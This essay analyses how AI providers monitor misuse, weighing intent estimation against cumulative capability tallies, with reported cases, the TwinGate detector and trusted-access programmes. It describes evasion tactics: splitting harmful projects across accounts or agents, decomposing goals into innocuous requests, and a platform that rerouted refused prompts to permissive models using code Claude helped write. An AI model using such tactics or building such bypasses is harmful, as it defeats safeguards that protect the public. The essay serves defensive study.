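Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Among the unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's could have caused moderate or high harm. Human reviewers, who saw 2,000 prompts, found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

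GPT-5 is also a stronger model than o3, so the training can't explain the whole difference. A second comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer but left safety on malicious prompts about the same. On the biology prompts, it did not improve safety, though it made the safe answers about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that the method helps when intent is unclear, but the biology results mostly show a gain in helpfulness.

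A cover story helps an impostor less against a model trained this way, because dangerous detail lowers the reward whatever reason the user gives. But the reward depends only on the prompt and the final answer, so it does not account for what the user has learned in other conversations.

Suppose each answer saves a user 10% of the work that remains on a harmful project, and the rules forbid only answers that save 20% or more. Every answer is allowed, but after ten of them the remaining work is 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original. The user has saved about 65% of the work.

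A monitor that evaluates each answer separately could likewise approve all five parts of the hypothetical project. A monitor that tracks cumulative capability also evaluates the content of answers, but it can stop the project at part 5 because it keeps a record of the earlier parts.

### What a false story gives away

Defenders of intent estimation can reply that a cover story also constrains the attacker, who has to keep every request consistent with it and avoid questions it doesn't explain. Someone posing as a vaccine researcher can't easily ask how to spread a pathogen in a crowded building. Even a claim that the monitor gives no weight at first can become evidence later if the user's work contradicts it.

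Anthropic describes a user who claimed to make equipment for the US defence industry but had Claude write a proposal in Chinese, more than 200 pages long, for a system to protect ships from torpedoes. Anthropic concluded that the user was probably connected with a Chinese defence manufacturer. The claim and the language of the proposal were strong evidence of deception when taken together, though neither would have meant much alone.

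In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to write emails to foreign suppliers that hid who would receive the goods. The buyer also had Claude write briefings to their director that openly described the effort as a way around European trade controls. The requests for prices, tender documents and lists of suppliers each looked mundane on their own. A capability tally would have recorded little, because any purchasing clerk needs the same help. The evidence of intent was the difference between what the buyer told the director and what the buyer hid from the suppliers.

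Changes of story are also informative. The attacker who misled Gemini asked for help, was refused, and only then mentioned a contest. A monitor that had seen both messages should have trusted the second less, but it shouldn't have treated the change as proof of deception, since a real contestant who was refused would also explain what the question was for.

Honest people also conceal things. Companies protect trade secrets, scientists keep unpublished results to themselves, and some users value their privacy. Concealment is stronger evidence when it hides the purpose of the work from people who would object to it, as the buyer's emails did. This evidence also helps only against impostors who make mistakes. A monitor that waits for a contradiction may not detect a careful impostor until the project is complete.

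The other reply concerns attackers whom the provider has already identified. Suppose a user announces a plan to kill people and then asks for the five parts in order. If the provider relied on the tally alone, the service would supply parts 1 to 4 before refusing, as it would for anyone else.

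## Whose history is counted, and what has to be stored

A dangerous user whose account is identified and closed can come back with another one. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. OpenAI discovered the user's second account only after police released the killer's name, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). A monitor that read only the second account would have had none of the history from the first.

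Both an intent estimate and a capability tally must be made for a defined unit, such as a session, an account, an organisation, a project or a group of agents. Linkage means establishing that requests from different sessions, accounts or agents serve the same person or project. Tests often assume this has already been done. Pramod and colleagues, for example, gave each monitor one complete conversation.

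*Magnet* (2026) reports experiments in which harmful goals spread over several sessions got past monitors that read one session at a time. It concludes that defenders should separate intent from accrued capability and track what a user has enabled the system to produce over time. To do this, a provider has to know which sessions belong to the same user.

### Two accounts under the limit

The impostor in the five-part example needs only two accounts to get around the tally. The impostor gets parts 1 to 4 on the first account, for 7 points, and part 5 on the second, for 5 points. Both accounts are under the limit of 8, so the service answers everything, and the impostor ends up with 12 points' worth of help and the complete project.

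Splitting the work across accounts also weakens an intent estimate. Suppose the odds that a random user is an attacker are 1 to 100,000, and each of the impostor's two accounts contains independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 300. A monitor that linked the accounts would multiply the ratios and reach odds of 0.9 to 1, close to an even chance, but one that scored them separately would reach only 1 to 333 for each. An intent monitor could still catch an account because of a careless remark, whereas a tally would not flag the account that has only part 5.

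The provider can't solve this by looking for pairs of accounts that would together complete the project. If 200 accounts hold parts 1 to 4 and another 300 hold only part 5, there are 60,000 pairs with a combined 12 points, of which perhaps one belongs to an impostor. If the impostor uses the same unusual network for both accounts, and one in 10,000 unrelated pairs shares a network by coincidence, a search for shared networks will find the impostor's pair and about six innocent ones.

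Real attackers do spread their activity across accounts. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single member. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into small tasks in later sessions. A monitor that linked those sessions to the earlier ones could use the refused requests as evidence of intent and add up the small tasks.

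Linking accounts can also bring in a lot of irrelevant work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small freelance team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary jobs. Merging all nine would leave an uplift tally unchanged, because ordinary work adds no points, but it would lower an intent score averaged over the whole record.

### One account, many people

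A monitor makes the opposite error when it treats several people as one. Suppose a student, a chemist and a toxicologist share a university account. The student gets parts 1 to 3 and the chemist gets part 4, which brings the account's total to 7. When the toxicologist asks for part 5, the service refuses, although the toxicologist's own total would have been only 5. The account's record doesn't show whether the three are working together. If they are, the refusal stopped them at the last part. If they never discuss their work, the refusal protected no one, because none of them was close to having the whole project.

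An intent estimate has a similar problem. If one person in 100,000 is malicious and 1,000 people share an account, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 1%. That figure is correct for the account but a thousand times too high for any one user.

Companies that build products on Claude routinely serve many people through one account. Anthropic suggests that they assign each user an ID, but lets them choose whether to pass the IDs on.

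Case 3 of Anthropic's September 2026 report involved an account opened with a randomly generated email address and operated through servers that hid its origin. Anthropic traced the logins to servers that a group of banned accounts had also used. A reseller used the account as a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour having Claude draft a complete grant application for research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system.

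The signs of evasion were good evidence against the reseller but much weaker evidence about the scientist, who may have known only that the service sold access to Claude. A tally for the whole account would have added that hour's work to the hazardous help the other customers had received. Once the total reached the limit, the service would have refused hazardous help to every customer, including those who had received none.

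### A platform that took refused questions elsewhere

The record in case 1 was also missing answers. The case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform used zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them, so there was little history for either kind of monitor to use.

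The platform's developers had also built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Suppose Claude supplies parts 1 to 4 but refuses part 5, which the competitor's model then supplies. Even with full records, Anthropic's tally would be 7 and the competitor's 5, as with the impostor's two accounts. The refusal would at least give Anthropic some evidence of intent.

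Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts directly to more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if a prompt that Claude would normally reject was sent to Claude. When this routing worked, Anthropic received no request from which to judge intent and had no answer to count toward cumulative uplift.

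Claude had written much of the code for this change, which the developers presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The code contained no hazardous biology, so it would have added nothing to a biological tally. An intent monitor could have flagged it as a sign of evasion, but many honest developers also want fewer mistaken refusals.

### Grouping requests without knowing who sent them

If attackers can change accounts so easily, a monitor might do better to ignore accounts. *TwinGate*, from April 2026, assumes that the service receives all requests in a single anonymous stream. Its monitor uses only the text to recognise requests that serve the same harmful purpose.

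To train the monitor, the designers collected 8,681 malicious goals and had three language models split each into harmless-looking requests. They kept a set of requests only if the combined answers were harmful and practical enough to get the highest rating. The same models split 250,625 harmless goals, so that the monitor couldn't identify attacks by their writing style. The designers also included 603,842 standalone harmless requests. They held back a tenth of the data for the final test.

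They then trained an encoder, a model that turns each text into a point in a mathematical space. Training moved the pieces of each malicious goal closer together, even when they had little in common on the surface, and moved harmless requests away from them. The training data also included each complete malicious goal as a shared reference point for its pieces, but the test data did not.

A second encoder, without this training, checks whether each new request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, TwinGate copies the earlier decision. Otherwise, TwinGate finds the nearest earlier request in the trained encoder's space and blocks the new request if the two are close enough. The first piece of a project normally gets through because it has nothing to match.

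In a test with one set of pieces per goal, TwinGate caught 77% of the malicious goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A goal counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one piece, even if the attacker didn't need that piece. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically got one or two answers before that. When the designers required three close matches instead of one, TwinGate caught 51% of the goals.

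The designers also tested TwinGate against attack software that could keep trying. The software succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate, rising to only 18% when the attacker had a full copy of the trained encoder. Failed attempts helped the defence because TwinGate stored them and compared later requests with them.

The false-positive rate applies to single requests, so it understates the risk to people who send many. At a rate of 0.2%, with independent errors, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. The harmless requests also came from general collections of instructions, so the test is weak evidence about specialists who need the same information as attackers. TwinGate could block the vaccine researcher's request for part 5 because a stranger had earlier asked for part 4.

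Memory is another limit. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about 6 million past requests, and at TwinGate's top speed of roughly 1,700 requests a second it would fill up in an hour. A patient attacker could wait for old requests to disappear. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests and keeps a merged entry for longer each time a new request matches it. Detection held up when the memory had room for a quarter of the traffic, but was much worse with room for a tenth. At full speed, a quarter of a month's traffic is about 1.1 billion requests. Storing them this way would take more than 180 such processors for each of TwinGate's two databases, although a provider could use cheaper storage.

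### A tally needs to know which answers belong together

TwinGate doesn't record answers, so it can't measure what anyone has learned. A tally could use a similar method to decide which answers to add together, but to conclude that part 4 on one account and part 5 on another belong to the same project, the provider would have to infer what both requests are for.

This inference is narrower than an estimate of malicious intent. A provider could conclude that five requests all serve one vaccine project without deciding whether the project is honest. TwinGate combines the two judgements, because it was trained to group only the pieces of malicious goals. A tally would need a model that could also group the pieces of harmless projects, including those that require dangerous information. That may be hard, since a version of TwinGate trained to group harmless pieces as well was much worse at detecting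 attacks.

### When no single agent has the whole goal

AI agents can divide a project without any one of them having a harmful aim. An orchestrator is an agent that plans a task and gives pieces of it to other agents. Suppose one agent handles parts 1 to 3, another part 4 and a third part 5. Their totals are 3, 4 and 5 points, and only the orchestrator has all 12.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes attacks in which agents work in separate user accounts and only the orchestrator has the harmful goal. These attacks could take more than twice as many actions before a standard monitor detected them. Reading one agent's conversation more carefully may not help, because its instructions describe an ordinary job.

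One remedy is to keep a single record for the whole task. *SafeFlow* (2026) combines the agents' messages, the tasks they delegate and their tool use into one graph, with marks that follow unsafe content as it passes between agents. A monitor could use such a graph to add up what the whole group has produced. The graph could also show when one agent was only checking another's explanation of part 4, so that the monitor didn't count that part twice.

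However, the graph can include only events that the software running the agents makes visible. A weapons group in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. People directed the work and spread it over several sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. When a person coordinates the agents, the plan may never appear in the provider's records, and the monitor has to infer it from the separate sessions.

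Giving a monitor more history does not always solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked the suspicious build-up caught it.

### Sharing records between companies

A pipeline can also combine models from several companies. One Chinese studio used Claude to hold conversations on deceptive dating apps, another model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to create images. Anthropic later shared its findings with the other AI companies, which can help them close accounts. But a tally could stop a project at part 5 only if it included the other companies' records while the project was still under way.

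*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) argues for a central reporting system because people can move to another provider after a ban or use several models to avoid detection. If companies shared intent estimates, one company's false alarm could follow an innocent person to every other service. If they shared tallies, they would pass on a factual record of the answers each user had received. But the companies would have to divide dangerous projects into the same parts, and more people would have access to the sensitive list of parts.

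Both kinds of sharing require two companies to recognise that they have the same customer, which is difficult when attackers use false names or resellers. Both also miss any help an attacker gets from a privately run open-weight model.

### What each method stores about a person

Both methods have to examine a lot of harmless conversation to find the hazardous parts. They differ in privacy mainly because of what they store afterwards.

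Estimating intent means inferring someone's motives. To justify the estimate, a provider may have to store an angry message or signs of a mental health crisis, and a wrong estimate can have serious consequences. OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

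A provider can also keep the judgement longer than the evidence for it. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic generally does not store customers' prompts and answers, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. If a result is wrong, the company may no longer have the conversation needed to correct it.

A tally stores less personal information and can be very small. If it covers 100 dangerous projects with 20 parts each, one yes-or-no entry per part takes 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, per user. Records for 10 million users would fit in 2.5 gigabytes, and the provider could keep them long after deleting the conversations.

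Those records would still be sensitive, because together they would list people who had received dangerous information. Thieves could use the list to choose whom to recruit or threaten, and the vaccine researcher's entries might reveal unpublished work. Users would also find it hard to prove that an entry was wrong once the provider had deleted the answers. Keeping a summary of each conversation has drawbacks too. *Magnet* found that simple methods of compressing the history were poorly suited to this task, because irrelevant content could cause them to lose the important parts.

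The standard period for keeping text is currently about a month. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs from its developer service for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* extends the company's 30-day rule for its most capable models to organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

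A month of records is enough to detect someone who sends hundreds of variations of one prompt in a short time, which is one of Anthropic's examples. But a provider that keeps only a month of records would miss an impostor who gets part 4 on day 1 and part 5 on day 40.

### Letting customers hold the history

Many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found the 30-day rule hard to accept because it gave Anthropic custody of their confidential data. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta on November 23. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that EFS lets customers keep the stored history in their own cloud storage, protected by their own encryption keys.

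According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the customer still has to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic software that scans them in occasional 15-minute sessions. If the software detects a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the report includes the category of harm and the IDs of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the conversations. The customer's security team reviews them and reports back to Anthropic.

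This record has gaps. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. The customer's team also can't read the protected safety records directly, so it presumably has to find the flagged conversations in its own logs.

The arrangement works well when the customer is the victim. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen access key can look ordinary one at a time. A bank knows better than Anthropic what its employees normally do. The arrangement works less well for a suspect customer like the platform in case 1, which had used zero data retention to hide its traffic, because under EFS such a customer would review the flags against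 itself. It would not escape notice entirely, since Anthropic would still receive the alerts and offers EFS only to eligible organisations.

EFS may also make linkage harder. If each scan covers only one customer's storage, as the design suggests, the monitor can't combine parts 1 to 4 from one company with part 5 from another. Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic had not said how long a period the monitor examines, which affects how far apart an attacker would have to space requests. With 30 days of stored data, the period presumably can't be much longer than a month. Anthropic describes searching for signs of serious misuse, which is closer to estimating intent than to tracking cumulative uplift.

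In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations. This lets an innocent customer show that it did nothing wrong, but a law firm, for example, may not be free to share its clients' secrets.

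### What the law might allow

Companies in the United States have considerable freedom to monitor their own services. De Mello Barreto explains that federal law restricts access to users' communications but makes exceptions, including for consent, the ordinary course of business and emergencies. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, though critics often question whether that is enough. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, applies to the government and not to private companies acting on their own.

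A law that required monitoring would be more open to challenge. Online services must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they don't have to look for it, and appeals courts have upheld the requirement partly for that reason. The government could similarly require AI companies to report any dangerous misuse they find, but a company might then choose not to look for it.

The government could also require companies to keep certain records, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 does for banks. That law requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because it covered specific categories of transactions and did not give the government direct access without legal process. This precedent seems to fit a capability tally, which records only answers on a defined list, better than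 an intent estimate, which can draw on anything a person has written.

The main argument against such a law comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to mobile phone location records. De Mello Barreto identifies three factors that matter under this decision: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether their collection is automatic and inescapable. Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than bank records, and people use chatbots for a growing range of purposes. The third factor is weaker for now because people choose what to type, but it may become stronger as companies build AI into everyday tools.

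De Mello Barreto suggests several limits that could make a monitoring law easier to defend. The law could restrict automated systems to searching for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, bar companies from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, and stop the police from using the data for other purposes. It could also create independent oversight boards and let users sue over improper access.

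These limits would suit a tally, because its list of parts already defines what to look for. De Mello Barreto also suggests deleting the data after a set period, which would cause more difficulty because an impostor could wait for entries to expire. If the law allowed companies to keep the entries for years but not the answers behind them, users would need some other way to challenge mistakes.

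## Using both measures to decide what to do

Even a provider that can link all of a person's requests has to decide what to do about the next one. If it refuses everyone who might be dangerous, it stops the vaccine researcher, and if it answers everyone who is probably honest, it sooner or later helps the impostor. One way to weigh these errors is to compare the average harm an answer would do with the value that a refusal would destroy. The provider should withhold the answer when

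probability of malice × added chance of success × size of the harm > value lost by refusing

The intent estimate is used as the probability of malice. The added chance of success is how much the answer would improve a malicious user's chances of completing the project. The capability tally helps to estimate this, because part 5 is much more useful to someone who already has the other four. The value lost includes the honest user's work and whatever the public would have gained from it. The provider should strictly multiply that value by the probability that the user is honest, but doing so changes little when malice is rare.

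### The rule in the five-part project

Suppose the harmful project would do $1 billion of damage, and part 5 would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points for an attacker who had the other parts. Refusing part 5 to an honest researcher costs $100,000 on average. A user whose record looks like the vaccine researcher's has about a 1% chance of being malicious, so the expected harm of answering is 0.01 × 0.10 × $1 billion, or $1 million. This is more than the cost of refusing, so the service should withhold part 5 even though the user is probably honest.

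The table compares the combined rule with a tally that has a limit of 8 points and an intent monitor that refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of being malicious. Refusing part 4 also costs $100,000, while refusing a textbook part costs $100.

| User and request | Chance of malice | Added chance of success | Expected harm | Both measures | Intent alone | Tally alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
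| Crime novelist asks for a textbook part | 20% | None | $0 | Answer | Withhold | Answer |
| User who has announced a plan to kill asks for part 4 | 50% | 2 points | $10 million | Withhold | Withhold | Answer |
| Unverified researcher asks for part 5 | 1% | 10 points | $1 million | Withhold | Answer | Withhold |
| Verified researcher asks for part 5 | 1 in 1,800 | 10 points | $56,000 | Answer | Answer | Withhold |

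Each measure alone gets two of the four cases wrong, and moving the thresholds doesn't help much. An intent monitor strict enough to withhold part 5 at a 1% chance of malice would refuse textbook material to even more people like the novelist. A tally strict enough to withhold part 4 from the would-be killer would also withhold it from every researcher.

### Whose chance of success?

The tally is only a starting point for estimating the added chance of success, because users may have obtained other parts elsewhere. Suppose someone with an empty record asks for part 5, and one in 20 of all the people who do this have the other four parts. The added chance then appears to be half a percentage point. At a 1% chance of malice, the expected harm is $50,000, so the service should answer.

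But that average should include only attackers, because honest users won't attempt the project. An attacker who asks for only the last part has probably collected the rest already. If half of such attackers have, the added chance of success is 5 percentage points and the expected harm is $500,000, which clearly justifies refusing.

Part 4 raises a similar problem. If the provider could be sure of withholding part 5, supplying part 4 would not improve an attacker's chances. The table lists 2 points for part 4 because the attacker might get part 5 from a second account or another company.

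### When the harm is very large

The rule also gives the highest probability of malice at which the service should still answer. This limit is the value lost by refusing, divided by the product of the added chance of success and the harm. For part 5, it is $100,000 ÷ (0.10 × $1 billion), or one in 1,000.

If the project could do $100 billion of damage, the highest acceptable probability falls to one in 100,000. That is the share of malicious users in the invented population of 10 million, so even a random member of the public would be at the limit. A verified researcher, at one in 1,800, would be far above it. The intent estimate still counts in the multiplication, but no realistic evidence of good faith could lower it enough to change the decision. The decision then depends on whether the answer would really help, which the tally is used to estimate.

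This reasoning can justify refusing almost anything if the provider counts a catastrophe on one side and only lost working hours on the other. A vaccine might prevent an outbreak that would also cost billions, and the value lost by refusing includes the chance of preventing it. The numbers are also very uncertain. If the true figure is $2 billion instead of the estimated $1 billion, the decision about the verified researcher reverses. The rule is therefore more useful for setting policy and identifying which assumptions matter than for deciding individual requests.

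### What a verification check changes

The figure of one in 1,800 comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose 90% of genuine researchers and 5% of impostors pass a check of their identity and employer. Among 100,000 researchers and 1,000 impostors, 90,000 researchers and 50 impostors pass, so passing the check lowers the odds that someone is an impostor from 1:100 to 1:1,800.

In this example, the check changes the decision about part 5 only if fewer than about 9% of impostors pass it. If half of them passed, perhaps by using stolen accounts, the odds would be 1 to 180 and the expected harm about $550,000. In the original example, 10,000 genuine researchers and 950 impostors fail the check, so 91% of the people who fail are honest. Failing is therefore a poor reason to close an account, though it is still a reason to withhold part 5.

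Verification also justifies raising the tally limit, but not removing it. Before the check, the service can supply help that raises an attacker's chance of success by at most 1 percentage point. After the check, the limit is 18 points. Help that added 30 points would still be too dangerous, and if the harm were ten times as large, this limit would fall to 1.8 points.

The provider might raise the vaccine researcher's tally limit from 8 to 12 points for this project, which is enough for all five parts, and leave it at 8 for every other project. A researcher who started collecting the parts of an unrelated weapon would still reach a limit, as would a thief who took over the account.

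### Matching the response to the evidence

When the tally is full but the user shows no sign of malice, the provider should use the mildest restriction and withhold only the part that would complete the project. It should explain that the decision depends on the material rather than on suspicion of the user, and say how to apply for verification. The explanation should stay general, since a refusal already gives an attacker some information. The user also needs a way to have the record corrected, because the monitor may have counted a vague answer as one of the parts.

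When a user's purpose is unclear and the possible harm is modest, the provider can ask for context. Asking requires no separate explanation or appeals process. A malicious user can invent an answer, so a plausible one should only slightly lower the provider's estimate of how likely the user is to have malicious intent.

Human review is more useful when both measures are high, or before any serious penalty. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the roughly 5,050 users flagged in the hypothetical 10-million-user service would take one person about 1,260 hours, or roughly eight months of work. The provider does not have to announce every review, but if a review leads to a restriction, the user should be told why and be able to appeal.

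Verification suits users with a high uplift tally, a plausible need and little evidence of malice. Those who fail should be told what was missing and allowed to try again, because most of them are honest.

Suspension depends mainly on intent. The user who announced a plan to kill should lose access even with only 3 points on the record. Because suspension also takes away harmless uses and implies wrongdoing, it needs the fullest explanation and an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. The provider may have to delay the explanation if the police are dealing with an immediate threat.

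The companies' rules for their restricted programmes give users less protection than this. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This gives someone with better documents a fair chance, but it doesn't help someone whose documents were fine and whose reviewer made a mistake. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* let OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

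### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Trusted access means giving verified users capabilities that a company withholds from the general public. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that nobody can reliably identify intent in technical dual-use work, and it now sells a model this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can get Mythos.

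The company began with a much smaller group of about 40 organisations, which had access to an early version called Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a general release would require safeguards that were both strong and precise, which no developer had yet, as far as Anthropic knew. Anthropic therefore chose who could use the model instead of relying on a monitor to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

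Fable's safeguards have since become more precise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software, but it sends requests for code that exploits them to the weaker Opus models. It does the same with requests for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, and still does so with professional biology.

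Safeguards like these reduce performance only slightly on mixed scientific work. On one test of scientific tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This average is a poor guide to the effect on virologists, because all of their work may fall in the blocked category.

### Who can get in

The table shows the main levels of access that the two companies offer for cybersecurity and biology.

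| Programme and level | Who can apply | What approval is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and fixing flaws |
| Anthropic cyber: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic cyber: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
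| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Advanced testing, with fewer refusals and access to specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organisations | Everyday biology, on an older model |
| OpenAI Rosalind Research | Eligible organisations, after further review | Frontier biology, including the newest Rosalind model |

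Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team access must describe its security controls, including background checks, and supply evidence of its work, preferably evidence that a reviewer can check in a public registry. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It reviews each Specialized application with the US government.

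Several requirements make an approved account harder to steal. Defense users must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they can't use long-lived keys. These rules address a method described in Anthropic's September misuse report, in which an attacker used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks.

Anthropic has a separate program for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, which is a simple version of raising one limit and leaving the others in place.

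OpenAI gives biologists access to its models in two ways. Vetted organisations can use its general models for biology if they prove who they are, show that the research fits their institution's mission, name someone responsible for handling insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the original criteria for access to GPT-Rosalind as work on human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance.

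### Monitoring after approval

Approved users are still monitored. Anthropic's cyber programme requires the company to keep users' data and allows people to review automated flags, with exceptions for some customers who hold their own records. The programme still prohibits extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery level has stricter monitoring than the Research level. Research-level organisations, which have passed more review, therefore get more capability and less monitoring. This makes sense if the review is good at excluding impostors, but it leaves less protection against any who pass.

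Neither company says it keeps a capability tally for users in these programmes, though their descriptions of monitoring are broad enough that they could be keeping one. The published limits cover the kind of work, who may do it and which systems they may test. Under those rules, an approved tester can apparently receive any amount of help of the approved kind.

### What the programmes have achieved

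OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how the company's access levels change a model's behaviour on advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login or chain several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused. For the riskiest work, nearly all the extra capability came with approval for Red, so an impostor would do the most damage with Red access.

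There are also signs of benefit. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that the program's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 possible problems in 65 open-source projects. It also lists 661 patches, 458 of which the projects' maintainers had accepted.

These figures show how much good approved users did, but not how many impostors got in. The best public evidence on impostors is Anthropic's September report, which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is encouraging, but few organisations had Mythos during those months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

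### Researchers without an institution

Both companies exclude individuals from their higher cybersecurity levels. An independent expert can apply for Defense or Daybreak Blue but not for Red Team or Daybreak Red, however good their record. A small testing firm may be able to get Red Team access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. The broader complaint is in the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

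A lab's location also affects how it can get access. GPT-Rosalind has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But only labs at US universities can use its academic plan. Labs elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement.

The companies respond partly with financial support. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund that offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. Its *Expanding support for scientists* announces up to $50,000 in credits for a research project, though at the time of the announcement biologists and chemists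 could spend them only on Opus-class models.

Subsidies help people who qualify but can't pay, but not capable researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. A tally could help these researchers more than the present arrangement does. An unverified biologist who asks Fable about professional research now gets a weaker model for the whole subject. Under a tally, the same biologist would get the stronger model's help with everything except the few answers that would complete something dangerous.

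### Institutions that may be complicit

Verification relies heavily on the employer to confirm that the applicant works there, authorise the tests and watch for insider threats. If the employer is running the harmful project, as the Soviet state did with Biopreparat, these assurances are all worthless.

If a complicit institute vouches for all its impostors, 100% of them pass the check, compared with 90% of genuine researchers. The odds that someone who passes is an impostor are then 1 to 90, slightly worse than the 1 to 100 before the check.

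To address this, Anthropic also assesses the institution. The October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including the risk that someone diverts the capability, the risk that a government compels access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. These criteria are sensible, but they also shut out honest scientists in countries with coercive governments, so reducing the danger from complicit institutions worsens the exclusion of independent and poorer researchers. The US government, which helps decide who gets Specialized access, has its own military and intelligence interests.

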